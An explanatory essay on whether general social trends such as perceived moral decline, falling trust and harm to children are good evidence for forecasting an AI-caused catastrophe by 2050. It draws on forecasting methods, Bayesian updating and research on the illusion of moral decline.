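# General social trends as evidence in forecasts of technological catastrophe

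## What the argument says and what is being forecast

People often treat the general condition of society, such as public morals, trust, violence or the welfare of children, as a sign of where a technology is heading. A general social trend is a change in society at large that is not specific to any one technology. The technology at issue today is usually artificial intelligence (AI), and a typical argument is that morals are declining and children are less safe, so AI will probably end in catastrophe. This argument uses a claim about the present to support a claim about the future. Judging that step draws on forecasting research, in which psychologists and economists ask people for probabilities of future events and, where they can, check the answers against what happened.

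The claim about the present is at first only a social complaint, an assertion that a trend exists and is bad, which measurement may or may not support. It is also vague, since "Children are less safe" could refer to traffic, crime, bullying, phones or AI itself. In The Star's *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help, says activist* (2026), Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, warns that chatbots are dangerous to children who turn to them when lonely. His complaint is about a product, and he could be entirely right about it even if children in general were as safe as they had ever been.

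### Turning the complaint into a question

The phrase "end in catastrophe" specifies neither a date nor a size. Metaculus, a forecasting website that records its users' accuracy, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. It suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The guide *'Operationalizable' questions* recommends that people who submit questions use a test proposed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could give a definite answer. A clairvoyant asked whether the US will decline as a world power would still have to ask what counts as decline.

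Loose wording can make it unclear how a forecasting question should resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that this harms both the forecasters and the people who use their forecasts to make decisions.

The running example comes much closer to passing the test if the question is whether AI will be the proximate cause, by the end of 2050, of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people. At today's population that means more than 800 million deaths, and "catastrophe" without qualification means an event of that size. "Proximate cause" means that the deaths follow directly from what AI systems do, or from what people do with them. An AI system launching missiles on its own would count, but a war between two countries over chip factories would not, although AI is indirectly involved.

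The question closely follows one that researchers have already put to forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) in May and June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" that kills, within a five-year period, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. The time limit distinguishes an event from a slow accumulation of deaths. The requirement that AI directly cause the catastrophe is harder to interpret. Some respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others thought the routes without AI were substantial risks themselves.

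The question also leaves out some existential catastrophes. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, and the second could in principle happen with few deaths. A forecaster who mainly fears that outcome needs a second question, which will be harder to write because it is difficult to verify by any date that the loss is permanent.

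### Four arguments in one sentence

People who say that moral decline points to an AI catastrophe can mean quite different things by it.

People who make this argument may regard the trend as a symptom. They would say that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that this gap causes both our present troubles and our risk of destroying ourselves. The website Second Renaissance describes such a "wisdom gap", calls it a major contributor to existential risk, and holds that growing wiser is central to addressing problems from mental health to climate change. A symptom can improve while its cause remains, as when aspirin lowers a fever but leaves an infection that can still cause organ failure. An improvement in the trend would therefore be reassuring only if the gap itself had narrowed.

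Others regard social conditions as a cause, arguing that a society that rewards winning the AI race over protecting bystanders will release unsafe systems. *Why We Can't Align AI Until We Align Ourselves*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work to argue that races between developers, harms that fall on outsiders and powerful incentives make the release of unsafe AI nearly certain. Firms can race each other even in a society whose morals are steady, so an argument from declining morals also needs a reason to think that worse morals would make the race worse.

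A third group treats the trend as a record of how institutions handled earlier technology. They argue that because we failed to protect children from the last invention, we will fail with a more dangerous one. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) draws lessons of this kind from social media, where companies' voluntary commitments did little about the harms, scientific evidence alone did not lead to timely remedies, and a lack of public data delayed intervention. The report applies these lessons only to chatbots. In *The Story of AI Might Be This*, Miller (2026), who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, argues that if developers can't reliably stop a chatbot from encouraging a child's suicide, there is little hope of controlling a far more capable system.

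The optimistic version of the argument is that society has become safer and has learned to live with each new technology, so the risk from AI is low. The Future of Life Institute's *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* accepts much of this history but rejects the conclusion. People invented fire alarms after fire and seat belts after cars, but the institute argues that with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology or strong AI, the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to learn from it. Optimists, like pessimists, therefore need to explain why a trend in society at large should carry over to AI.

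Suppose that child abuse fell by half over the next ten years. This would bear on the forecast differently under each view. On the symptom view, it would matter whether people had become wiser or the police had merely become more efficient. On the causal view, the fall matters only if the treatment of children affects how companies build AI. Someone arguing from the record would want to know which institution caused the fall, and whether that kind of institution will oversee AI.

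### The vocabulary of forecasting

A probability forecast gives a number for how likely an event is. A weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain can be checked only over a long run of days on which she gave that number. If it rained on half of them, her forecasts were wrong, though a single dry day wouldn't show that. Nobody can run that check on catastrophes, which is one reason to be careful about the numbers that follow.

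Flight delays can illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose that 20 of the last 100 evening flights on some route left late. The base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, is 20%. Those 100 flights are the reference class, the set of cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. If she had chosen all the airline's flights, or only flights in January, she would have got a different base rate. She can't calculate which class is right. The choice is much harder for AI. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) considers grouping AI with other things that people say could cause extinction, such as asteroids and gamma-ray bursts, but gives a reason to distrust this grouping, which is that an advanced AI would be an agent rather than an accident like an asteroid.

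If the traveller knows nothing else about tonight's flight, 20% is her prior, the probability she holds before she considers a given piece of evidence. To update it she converts it to odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Now she sees that her aircraft has not yet arrived from its previous trip. Suppose that this is so before 60% of late departures and before 10% of punctual ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 6. In general the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the outcome is coming, divided by how probable it is if the outcome is not. The updating rule is a multiplication:

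new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here that gives 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or odds of 3 to 2, so the missing aircraft has tripled her probability estimate to 60%.

Suppose she had noticed instead that the airport café was crowded, as it is before 50% of late departures and 45% of punctual ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so her estimate rises from 20% to about 22%. Her observation is correct, but it is weak evidence of a delay because the café is crowded almost as often before punctual departures.

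In the running example, "probably" means more than 50%, or odds better than 1 to 1. Someone who starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 19 to pass 50%. That means moral decline and danger to children would have to be more than 19 times as probable in a world on its way to an AI catastrophe as in a world that isn't. Someone who starts at 1% would need a ratio above 99.

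A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that some other event happens. The traveller might put the chance of delay at 65% if it snows and 15% if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of snow, the overall chance of delay is 0.10 × 65% + 0.90 × 15% = 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for conditional forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 1% if AI progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. The figure was 5% if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. An overall forecast of catastrophe also requires a probability for each kind of progress.

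### Fixing the threshold and the deadline

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if an outcome will occur with how probable it is if the outcome won't, so the ratio can't be calculated until the outcome is defined. This is the main reason to set the threshold and deadline before weighing any evidence. For example, reports of chatbots harming children may be good evidence that AI will one day be involved in an accident with dozens of deaths, but they could be very weak evidence about 800 million deaths.

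Forecasts depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median expert gave a probability of 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. For the 10% threshold and the same deadline, the experts' figures are the 1% and 5% above. A debater who leaves "catastrophe" undefined can defend the claim about the smaller event when challenged and later return to the larger one, perhaps without noticing. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a hypothetical war between great powers in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. If that war killed exactly 600 million, it would still fall short of the 10% threshold.

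Deadlines matter in the same way. On the assumption of rapid progress, the experts' median forecast rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Without a deadline, the pessimist can never be proved wrong, because the catastrophe may still be coming, and the optimist can count each year without a catastrophe as support. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates and rules out phrases like "in this century". However, Karger and colleagues point out that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, and they suggest pairing each with short-run indicators that experts expect to correlate with the long-run outcome. A general social trend could serve as such an indicator if somebody showed that it correlates with the outcome.

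### Declinism

The belief that one's society is declining is called declinism, and it has a long history. Edward Gibbon, writing between 1776 and 1788, blamed the fall of the Roman Empire on its citizens' gradual loss of civic virtue. Many Europeans of the 1880s and 1890s thought they were living through an age of degeneracy, and the best-known book to express this mood, Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West*, appeared in 1918. In the 1960s, some commentators saw the Beatles as a symptom of decline. In the United States, the feeling returned with Sputnik in 1957, the Vietnam War, the rise of Japan and then the rise of China. In a 2015 British survey, 70% of respondents agreed that things were worse than they used to be, although Britons were richer and longer-lived than ever. Part of the explanation may be that older people remember best what happened to them between about 10 and 30,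 and the present suffers by comparison. Declinists are not always wrong, since societies do sometimes fall, as Rome did, and a warning may look foolish later because it prompted people to fix the problem. But people have made this complaint in nearly every generation, and a great many of the catastrophes they expected never came.

General pessimism may also affect people's forecasts of unrelated catastrophes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports forecasts of natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The third of respondents most concerned about AI put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least concerned third put it at 0.01%. Since AI has no obvious bearing on asteroids, general pessimism could explain the gap, although people who have studied how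 catastrophes unfold might also have reasons to rate all of them as more likely.

### The order of work

Anyone judging the running example or making the forecast first writes down the question, including its threshold, deadline and causal clause. They then check that the trend is real, which takes more than surveys of people's impressions of moral decline. If it is real, how far it should move the estimate depends on which of the four arguments is being made and on how well social indicators have predicted outcomes such as state failure and political unrest when researchers tested them. Chatbot harm to children needs separate treatment because it is evidence about AI systems and the companies that make them.

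The forecaster chooses a base rate only after checking whether the trend exists, because a trend that does not exist does not need to be weighed. A textbook would put the base rate first, but multiplication gives the same product in any order. The forecaster then considers mechanism-specific evidence, which concerns the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as what an AI system can do and whether it stays within its instructions.

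Finally, the forecaster combines the results and looks for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would shift the forecast of at least one side in a dispute. A well-written question won't produce agreement by itself. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued over such questions for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views.

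## Checking whether the trend is real

Pollsters can study whether people are getting worse by asking the public to compare the present with the past, or by asking only about the present and repeating the question with a new sample ten years later. The first method measures what people believe about the trend, while the second measures the trend itself, though only roughly. The two methods give opposite answers about everyday morality.

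### What people believe about moral decline

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) compared the two kinds of evidence, using old polls and new surveys of about 12.5 million people. On 177 poll items between 1949 and 2019, representative samples of Americans said whether other people's morality had changed. A majority said it had declined on 84% of the items. In 59 other countries, 354,120 people answered 58 such items between 1996 and 2007, and a majority reported decline on 86% of them.

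Respondents did see improvement in some areas. When pollsters asked about particular groups, 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 51% said the same of people with physical disabilities. The belief in general decline persisted even when Mastroianni and Gilbert paid people for accurate answers.

The old polls rarely said which past they meant, so the two psychologists ran their own surveys in 2020. They asked 698 Americans to rate on a seven-point scale how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times. The average rating was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. In another survey, older participants reported a larger total decline than younger ones, but only because they had more years to cover. The decline per year was about the same. Both liberals and conservatives perceived a decline, but conservatives perceived a larger one. People blamed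 the decline both on individuals getting worse as they aged and on worse generations replacing better ones.

Mastroianni and Gilbert's other conclusion, that Americans have reported moral decline at the same rate for 70 years, is less secure. *Bad to worse?* (2026), a post on the blog Just the Social Facts, points out that the 177 items include more than 70 different questions, some about neighbours and some about crime, and that the analysis doesn't account for which question was asked. For example, pessimism about "moral values" might rise from 80% in 1980 to 90% in 2010, while pessimism about neighbours rose from 60% to 70%. If pollsters mostly asked about values in 1980 and about neighbours in 2010, the pooled figure would fall even though pessimism had risen on both questions. The post also follows two frequently repeated questions separately. Satisfaction with the country's direction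 in morals and ethics has clearly fallen, but answers about whether moral values are getting better or worse show no clear trend. Pessimism may therefore have grown, but that wouldn't establish whether the pessimists are right.

### What people report about those around them

To find out, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. They found 107 in the United States, which about 4.5 million people answered between 1965 and 2020. For example, pollsters asked whether people had been treated with respect throughout the previous day, had been mugged in the past year, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. The answers hardly changed. Another 33 samples from outside the United States, with 7.4 million respondents, gave a similar result. The analysis treats each question separately, so the objection about pooling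 does not apply here.

The most detailed criticism is *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to the essay, only one of these American series begins in the 1960s and three in the 1970s. Most cover roughly 2000 to 2015, but people who miss the good old days are seldom thinking of 2000. In the series from the 1960s, respondents were asked whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. The share saying yes rose only from 34% to 37%, although the violent crime rate rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level. The essay suggests that many people had moved to the suburbs and felt as safe there as they had once felt in the city.

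The essay also questions the statistic Mastroianni and Gilbert used to measure stability. They judged the answers stable because the survey year explained, on average, less than 0.3% of the variance in responses. Yet on one of the questions they classed as stable, the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to about 30% in 50 years. The essay's author suspects that "variance explained" makes large changes look small, but he isn't sure.

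A short calculation supports him. Answers to a yes-or-no question differ so much between individuals that the year explains little of the variation even when the average moves a long way. If the trusting share slides evenly from 45% to 30%, it averages 37.5%, and the variance of individual answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The variance due to the year is the square of the slide divided by 12, which is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The share of variance explained is then:

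0.0019 ÷ 0.234 ≈ 0.008

That is 0.8%, the same figure the essay quotes for the trust question. So the share of people who trust others can fall by a third while the year explains less than 1% of the variance. By the same arithmetic, if half of people answer "yes" to a question, that share could move by about nine points while the year explains only about 0.3%. The statistic can't rule out moderate changes, and the direction of the changes matters more. According to Mastroianni, some items rose slightly and others fell slightly, with no movement on average. The trust question is also noisy in its early years, and the line can look steep or nearly flat depending on which 1970s survey it starts from.

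Laboratory experiments can test for a decline in decency without relying on anyone's impressions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Researchers who combined 511 experiments on cooperation expected to find that it had fallen since the 1950s, but Harvard University's *‘Moral breakdown is a fake problem’* reports that it had risen by about 10%. When Mastroianni and Gilbert asked people to guess the change, most thought cooperation had declined. Games for small sums are very different from everyday life, but a steep fall in decency should have reduced cooperation in them at least slightly.

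Overall, the evidence is strongly against a steep fall in everyday kindness since about 2000. There is much less evidence about the longer period that most complaints refer to.

### Why people might see a decline that isn't there

Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that two well-known biases combine. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the news reports plenty of it, so the present looks bad. The bad feelings attached to memories also fade faster than the good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time. Someone with both biases would see decline every year even if nothing changed.

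If this is right, the illusion should weaken or reverse when people think about those they know, because most of what they hear about friends and colleagues is good. It should also weaken for periods before they were born, which they can't remember. In the experiment on acquaintances, 283 participants said that people in general had become worse since 2005, but that the people they had known throughout that time had become better.

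In Study 5b, the experiment about earlier periods, 387 participants rated people in 2021 at 4.27, people in the year the participants turned 20 at 4.96, and people in the year the participants were born at 5.13. They rated people 20 years before their birth at 5.14 and people 40 years before it at 5.05. Participants of every age therefore placed the start of the decline at about the time they were born.

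Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes an independent replication of Study 5b. The team registered its analysis in advance, recruited 721 people and kept the 533 who passed its checks for things like attention and consistent answers. Ratings were 0.31 points lower for the year participants turned 20 than for their birth year, and another 0.73 points lower for the present. Both differences between dates before birth were under 0.1 points, which was too small to matter by the team's test. The replication is very strong evidence that people hold this pattern of belief, but it doesn't show whether the belief is false, because participants reported only their impressions.

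It also doesn't show that biased memory is the cause, as Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge. The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests instead that people absorb the moral standards of their childhood and then watch society move away from them. Decline would still seem to begin around birth, but people would be noticing a real change in standards. If this is right, the distant past should look worse than the recent past, because its standards were different too. The original ratings lean slightly that way, at 5.05 for 40 years before birth and 5.14 for 20 years before. The replication found a gap of the same size, but the gap is too small to show which explanation is right.

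*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tried to change people's picture of the past. It randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1930, or the current model GPT-5.5. Participants also predicted how their model would judge morally contested situations. Afterwards, those who had talked with Talkie showed less of the illusion than those who had talked with GPT-5.5. The illusion therefore seems to depend partly on a picture of the past that people can revise. However, Talkie is also smaller and less coherent, so the age of its training text may not be the only reason for the difference. The contested situations could also have led participants to react to the attitudes of 1930, which are weak evidence of how kindly neighbours behaved.

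### Whether kindness can stand for morality

According to an Astral Codex Ten post, none of the roughly 100 American survey questions about current morality concerned sex, marriage, drugs, patriotism, hard work or religion. The post gives the example of someone born in 1940 who learned that morality meant going to church, staying chaste and avoiding drugs. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50% and marijuana use had risen from 4% to 49%. That person would have seen a real change, which polls about politeness to strangers would not measure.

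The philosopher Tim Sommers points out in *Why Is the World in Moral Decline?* (2023) that the same thing can happen on the political left. Someone who thinks abortion rights are essential to women's standing as full human beings might see the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, as a steep moral decline. People can be pleasant to one another and still be corrupt by someone's standards.

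Mastroianni replied on a University of Chicago podcast that by morality he meant something narrower, the way people treat one another in everyday life, and that "The Illusion of Decline in Interpersonal Prosociality" was too long for the title. He also maintains that most people have respect and kindness in mind when they complain of moral decline. The 2020 surveys support him to some extent, since respondents still reported a decline when asked explicitly about kindness and honesty.

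The critic accepted part of this in a follow-up post, *Open Thread 283*. He agreed that the 2020 surveys at least prove the point about kindness and honesty for the current generation, but he thought the paper had implied a grander claim. He also worried that the word "kind" changes meaning. The biblical Abraham fed any guest who came to his door, which is more than most modern people do, but he also kept slaves.

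Mastroianni and Gilbert respond to the problem of shifting meanings by noting that most of their questions concern specific acts. The words "stranger" and "line" are unlikely to have changed meaning between 2010 and 2020 in a way that hides a fall in courtesy. This is a good answer for those acts, but an act can become rarer for reasons unrelated to character, as when people carry fewer strangers' suitcases because suitcases now have wheels.

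The reply works for kindness and honesty but does not settle the wider complaint about moral decline. Anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe from moral decline therefore has to say which kind of morality has declined. A fall in churchgoing is much easier to document than a fall in kindness, but it is less clear why lower church attendance would make an AI system more dangerous.

### Complaints about children and their technology

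Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, ran five preregistered studies with 3,458 American adults on the complaint that children are getting worse. The questions concerned respect for authority, intelligence and enjoyment of reading. Participants compared today's children with themselves as children, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Kids These Days*.

Adults saw a decline in all three traits, especially in the traits they had themselves. Authoritarian adults were especially likely to think that children had become less respectful, intelligent adults to think that children had become less intelligent, and well-read adults to think that children enjoyed reading less. The follow-up study *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* describes a proposed mechanism in which well-read adults remember the children of their own day as well-read too, so today's children seem worse by comparison.

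If children were reading less, it's not obvious why people who read a lot should see a larger decline. They might be better judges of reading, but that explanation works poorly for intelligence, because average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century. Protzko goes further, saying that the generations are not objectively in decline, but these experiments couldn't establish that. They measured what adults believe about children, and a biased observer may still be right. They do show that an adult's confident impression of children is poor evidence of what children are like.

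People who think the young are in decline often blame a new technology. Socrates thought writing would make learners forgetful, and in the sixteenth century Conrad Gessner complained that printing bombarded people with information. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience with it. *Social media and moral panics* places social media after penny dreadfuls, pinball machines, comic books and violent videos, which adults also feared would harm the young.

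In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, a historical and theoretical review with no experimental results, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) asks why technology panics keep recurring and why research does so little to settle them. She argues that when a new technology spreads among children, a worried public and its politicians turn to psychologists for answers. In her account, psychologists start again each time because they have no theory that would let them apply what they learned about radio to television, or about television to phones. Good evidence therefore arrives slowly, which delays any policy that might help. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes her warning that psychologists should ask whether their part in the cycle brings a net benefit.

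Orben's account explains why alarm about a new medium is weak evidence of harm, since alarm appears with nearly every medium. It doesn't show that the alarm is always mistaken. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* notes that worries about privacy faded as people got used to portable cameras and later to drones, and suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade too. But lists of past panics consist largely of fears that came to look excessive. They leave out the worries about cigarettes and leaded petrol, which were also once new products, because nobody now describes those worries as panics.

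### Changes that measurement supports

Polling supports some complaints, including that Americans trust their government less than they used to. Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans whether they trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time", in a series now maintained by the Pew Research Center. About three-quarters gave one of those answers at the start, about a fifth did in 2020, and 17% did in 2025. The evidence for this large decline does not depend on anyone's memory, because it comes from answers recorded over more than 60 years to nearly the same question. But the polls measure opinion, so the decline could mean that government has become less trustworthy or that citizens have become harder to satisfy.

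Trust in government, trust in other people, and the belief that other people are good are also three different things. Demsas (2026), in *Why Americans think other Americans are bad people*, discusses a Pew survey in which the United States was the only one of 25 countries where a majority rated their fellow citizens' morals as bad. In Indonesia, 92% rated them as good, yet in another survey only 4.6% of Indonesians had said that most people can be trusted. Across the countries, Demsas found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between the two measures. A fall in one of the three is not proof of a fall in another. The Pew survey is also a single reading, so although it can show that Americans are unusual, it can't show whether their views have changed.

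Repeated surveys show that religious affiliation has fallen in Britain and the United States, according to *Virtues as protective factors for adolescent mental health*. Researchers can track moral opinions in the same way. *Global directions of change in moral norms* identifies 33 questions, on matters such as divorce, abortion and euthanasia, that international surveys have asked at least twice. Some measured changes contradict the usual complaint about moral decline. Young people in England drink less than they used to, and pupils interviewed for *Young people’s explanations for the decline in youth drinking in England* described their generation as more mature and responsible than earlier ones.

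### Adolescent mental health and social media

Adolescent mental health is the hardest current case because the trend is well supported but its cause is disputed. In American surveys, the share of adolescents reporting depression rose sharply after about 2010. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause because they replaced sleep, play and time with friends at that time. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents online, replied in a review in *Nature* that researchers who had looked for large effects had mostly found small or mixed ones. She also pointed out that causation may run the other way, because young people who are already struggling use social media differently.

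The two sides therefore disagree about much less than their heated argument suggests. In 2025, Valerio Capraro and more than 120 other researchers with a wide range of views published a consensus statement. They largely agreed that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries over the previous 20 years, but the evidence that phones and social media had caused the decline was mostly correlational. *The InterSECT Framework* lists many other possible causes alongside social media: pressure at school and work, worry about climate change and money, less sleep, less exercise and more loneliness.

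Teenage depression in the US has also fallen since the argument began. In the government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of 12-to-17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from about 21% in 2021 to about 15% in 2024. Young people kept using social media during those years. This counts against social media as the whole explanation, although the end of the pandemic could account for some of the fall. A forecaster who extended the trend from 2010 to 2021 would have wrongly predicted a further rise.

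### Counting harm to children

Statistics on child safety usually count reports, and reports can rise because children suffer more harm, because people report more of it, or because an agency counts more kinds of event. Suppose that 1,000 assaults on children take place in a city in one year and people report 20% of them. Ten years later there are 800 assaults, but a new hotline has raised the reporting rate to 40%. Reports have gone from 200 to 320, a rise of 60%, while assaults have fallen by 20%. If the agency has also begun to count threatening messages, and receives 100 reports of those, its total is 420, more than double the number ten years earlier.

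American figures on online child abuse have both problems. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports from technology companies, received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because companies could now bundle many reports about one incident, and the center counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024. Reports of online enticement, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, nearly tripled in the same year, but Congress also first required companies to report enticement that year. Enticement may well have increased, but the rise in reports can't show by how much.

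A forecaster can separate these causes to some extent. Surveys that ask young people about their experiences include incidents that nobody reported. Deaths are harder to miss or redefine than other harms. An agency that has widened its definition may be able to recount recent cases under the old one. If the survey results, deaths and recounted cases all move in the same direction, the change is probably real.

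### A test for any claimed trend

Someone who says that children are less safe than they used to be should be able to answer five questions:

1. What is the indicator? Child deaths, assaults, reports to a hotline and parents' worries can all move in different directions.
2. Has its definition stayed the same? This includes the wording of a survey question, the ages that count as childhood and the events that a company must report by law.
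3. Which population does it cover? A rise in depression among American teenagers is not a rise among the world's children, and the forecast concerns a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of the world's people.
4. When does the series start? Violent crime in the United States is well above its level in the early 1960s and below its level in 1990, so a speaker can truthfully say that it has risen or that it has fallen.
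5. Who chose the start date, and had they already seen the figures? A campaigner who has seen the whole series can begin at its lowest point, and a company defending its product can begin at the highest.

A simple check for the last two questions is to move the start date five years in each direction. If the trend disappears, the claim depended mostly on the choice of date. If it remains, the forecaster can then estimate its likelihood ratio.

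## Working out how far a trend should move the forecast

Even a real, well-measured and alarming trend can be nearly worthless as evidence that AI will kill a tenth of the world's people by 2050. Its value depends on whether it is one of the causes that make the catastrophe likely or only a symptom of them.

### The trend as a symptom

The updating rule in the flight example was Bayes' rule in odds form. If C is the catastrophe and E is the evidence, the full rule is:

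P(C|E) ÷ P(not C|E) = [P(C) ÷ P(not C)] × [P(E|C) ÷ P(E|not C)]

P(C|E) means the probability of C given E. The left side is the new odds, the first bracket is the old odds, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(C|E) equals P(C) × P(E|C) ÷ P(E), and P(not C|E) equals P(not C) × P(E|not C) ÷ P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate how probable the evidence was overall.

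Suppose her prior is an illustrative 2%, which gives odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Her evidence is that most people say morals are declining. She imagines many futures that could follow from what she knows, and calls those with an AI catastrophe by 2050 doomed worlds and the rest safe worlds. If she thinks people make this complaint in 85% of doomed worlds and 85% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her forecast stays at 2%. The complaint may be sincere and even correct, but it doesn't help her tell which kind of world she is in.

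Now suppose she thinks the complaint occurs in 90% of doomed worlds and 80% of the others. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125, the new odds are about 0.0230, and the forecast rises to about 2.2%. She would need a ratio above 49 for the forecast to pass 50%.

A complaint this common can't have a ratio of 49. Its frequency in doomed worlds can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its frequency in safe worlds. A ratio of 49 would therefore require the complaint to occur in no more than about 2% of safe worlds. If it occurs in 85% of them, the ratio is at most 1.18, and the forecast can't rise above about 2.3% even if people complain in every doomed world. This limit is useful because it can be estimated from the many safe periods in history, whereas nobody has observed a doomed world. Each generation that complained of moral decline and then avoided catastrophe adds to the evidence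 that the complaint is common in safe worlds.

Earlier generations also complained about morals, but they weren't building AI. Because of that difference, the prior probability of catastrophe should be higher for a generation that can build dangerous machines. The difference makes today's complaints stronger evidence, with a higher likelihood ratio, only if there is also some reason to think that people approaching an AI catastrophe complain about morals more than other people do.

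A measured trend can be stronger evidence than a complaint because it may be less common in safe worlds. Suppose a large fall in trust occurs in 45% of doomed worlds and 30% of safe ones. The ratio is 1.5, which raises a 2% forecast to about 3%. Nobody has the data to calculate those two percentages, so a forecaster who uses them should try other plausible values and see how much the forecast changes.

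The same arithmetic applies when people don't complain. With the 90% and 80% figures, the complaint is missing in 10% of doomed worlds and 20% of safe ones. That ratio of 0.5 would cut the forecast to about 1%. General contentment with public morals would therefore be much more informative than general discontent, because it would be much more surprising.

### Choosing one bad trend from many

These calculations assume that the forecaster chose the trend before she knew how it had turned out, but people who argue from social trends usually choose one because it has got worse. They could have chosen divorce, loneliness, teenage depression, violent crime, church attendance, test scores or many other things.

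Suppose there are 20 such indicators, and each has a 20% chance of worsening noticeably over ten years in a safe world and a 40% chance in a doomed world. Suppose also, for simplicity, that they move independently. If a forecaster names one indicator in advance and it then worsens, the likelihood ratio in favor of the doomed world is 0.40 ÷ 0.20 = 2.

Someone who searches all 20 for a bad one learns only that at least one has worsened. The probability of that is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 98.8%, in a safe world and 1 − 0.6²⁰, or more than 99.9%, in a doomed one. The ratio is about 1.01, so the searcher's graph should barely change an audience's odds, even though the same graph would double them if it came from the careful forecaster.

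Giving several examples doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a speaker cites four indicators that have worsened. Multiplying gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which would raise a 2% forecast to about 25%. But if the other 16 indicators did not worsen, each of those has a ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. The ratio for all 20 is:

2⁴ × 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.16

The full set of indicators is therefore evidence against a catastrophe, because four of the 20 trends are bad, as expected in a safe world, whereas about eight would be bad in a doomed one. Real indicators tend to move together, so a calculation using them would give a less extreme answer in both directions. The remedy is to list the indicators before looking at the figures, or at least to ask how many others the speaker could have chosen.

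### Finding out about a risk and changing it

In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord looks at how the threats to humanity's future have changed since his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He separates two kinds of change in risk, and climate change is an example of both. Efforts to limit emissions have put them on a lower path than they would otherwise have followed, which Ord counts as a causal reduction in the risk. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to one of 2.5–4°C. The new estimate didn't alter the climate, but it made extreme warming less likely in their forecasts by showing that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

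Falling trust should move a forecast whether it is a cause of the risk or merely a symptom, but a campaign that restores trust and changes nothing else would reduce the risk only if falling trust is a cause. Learning of a symptom changes the forecast but not the risk itself, just as a new estimate of the climate's sensitivity doesn't cool the planet.

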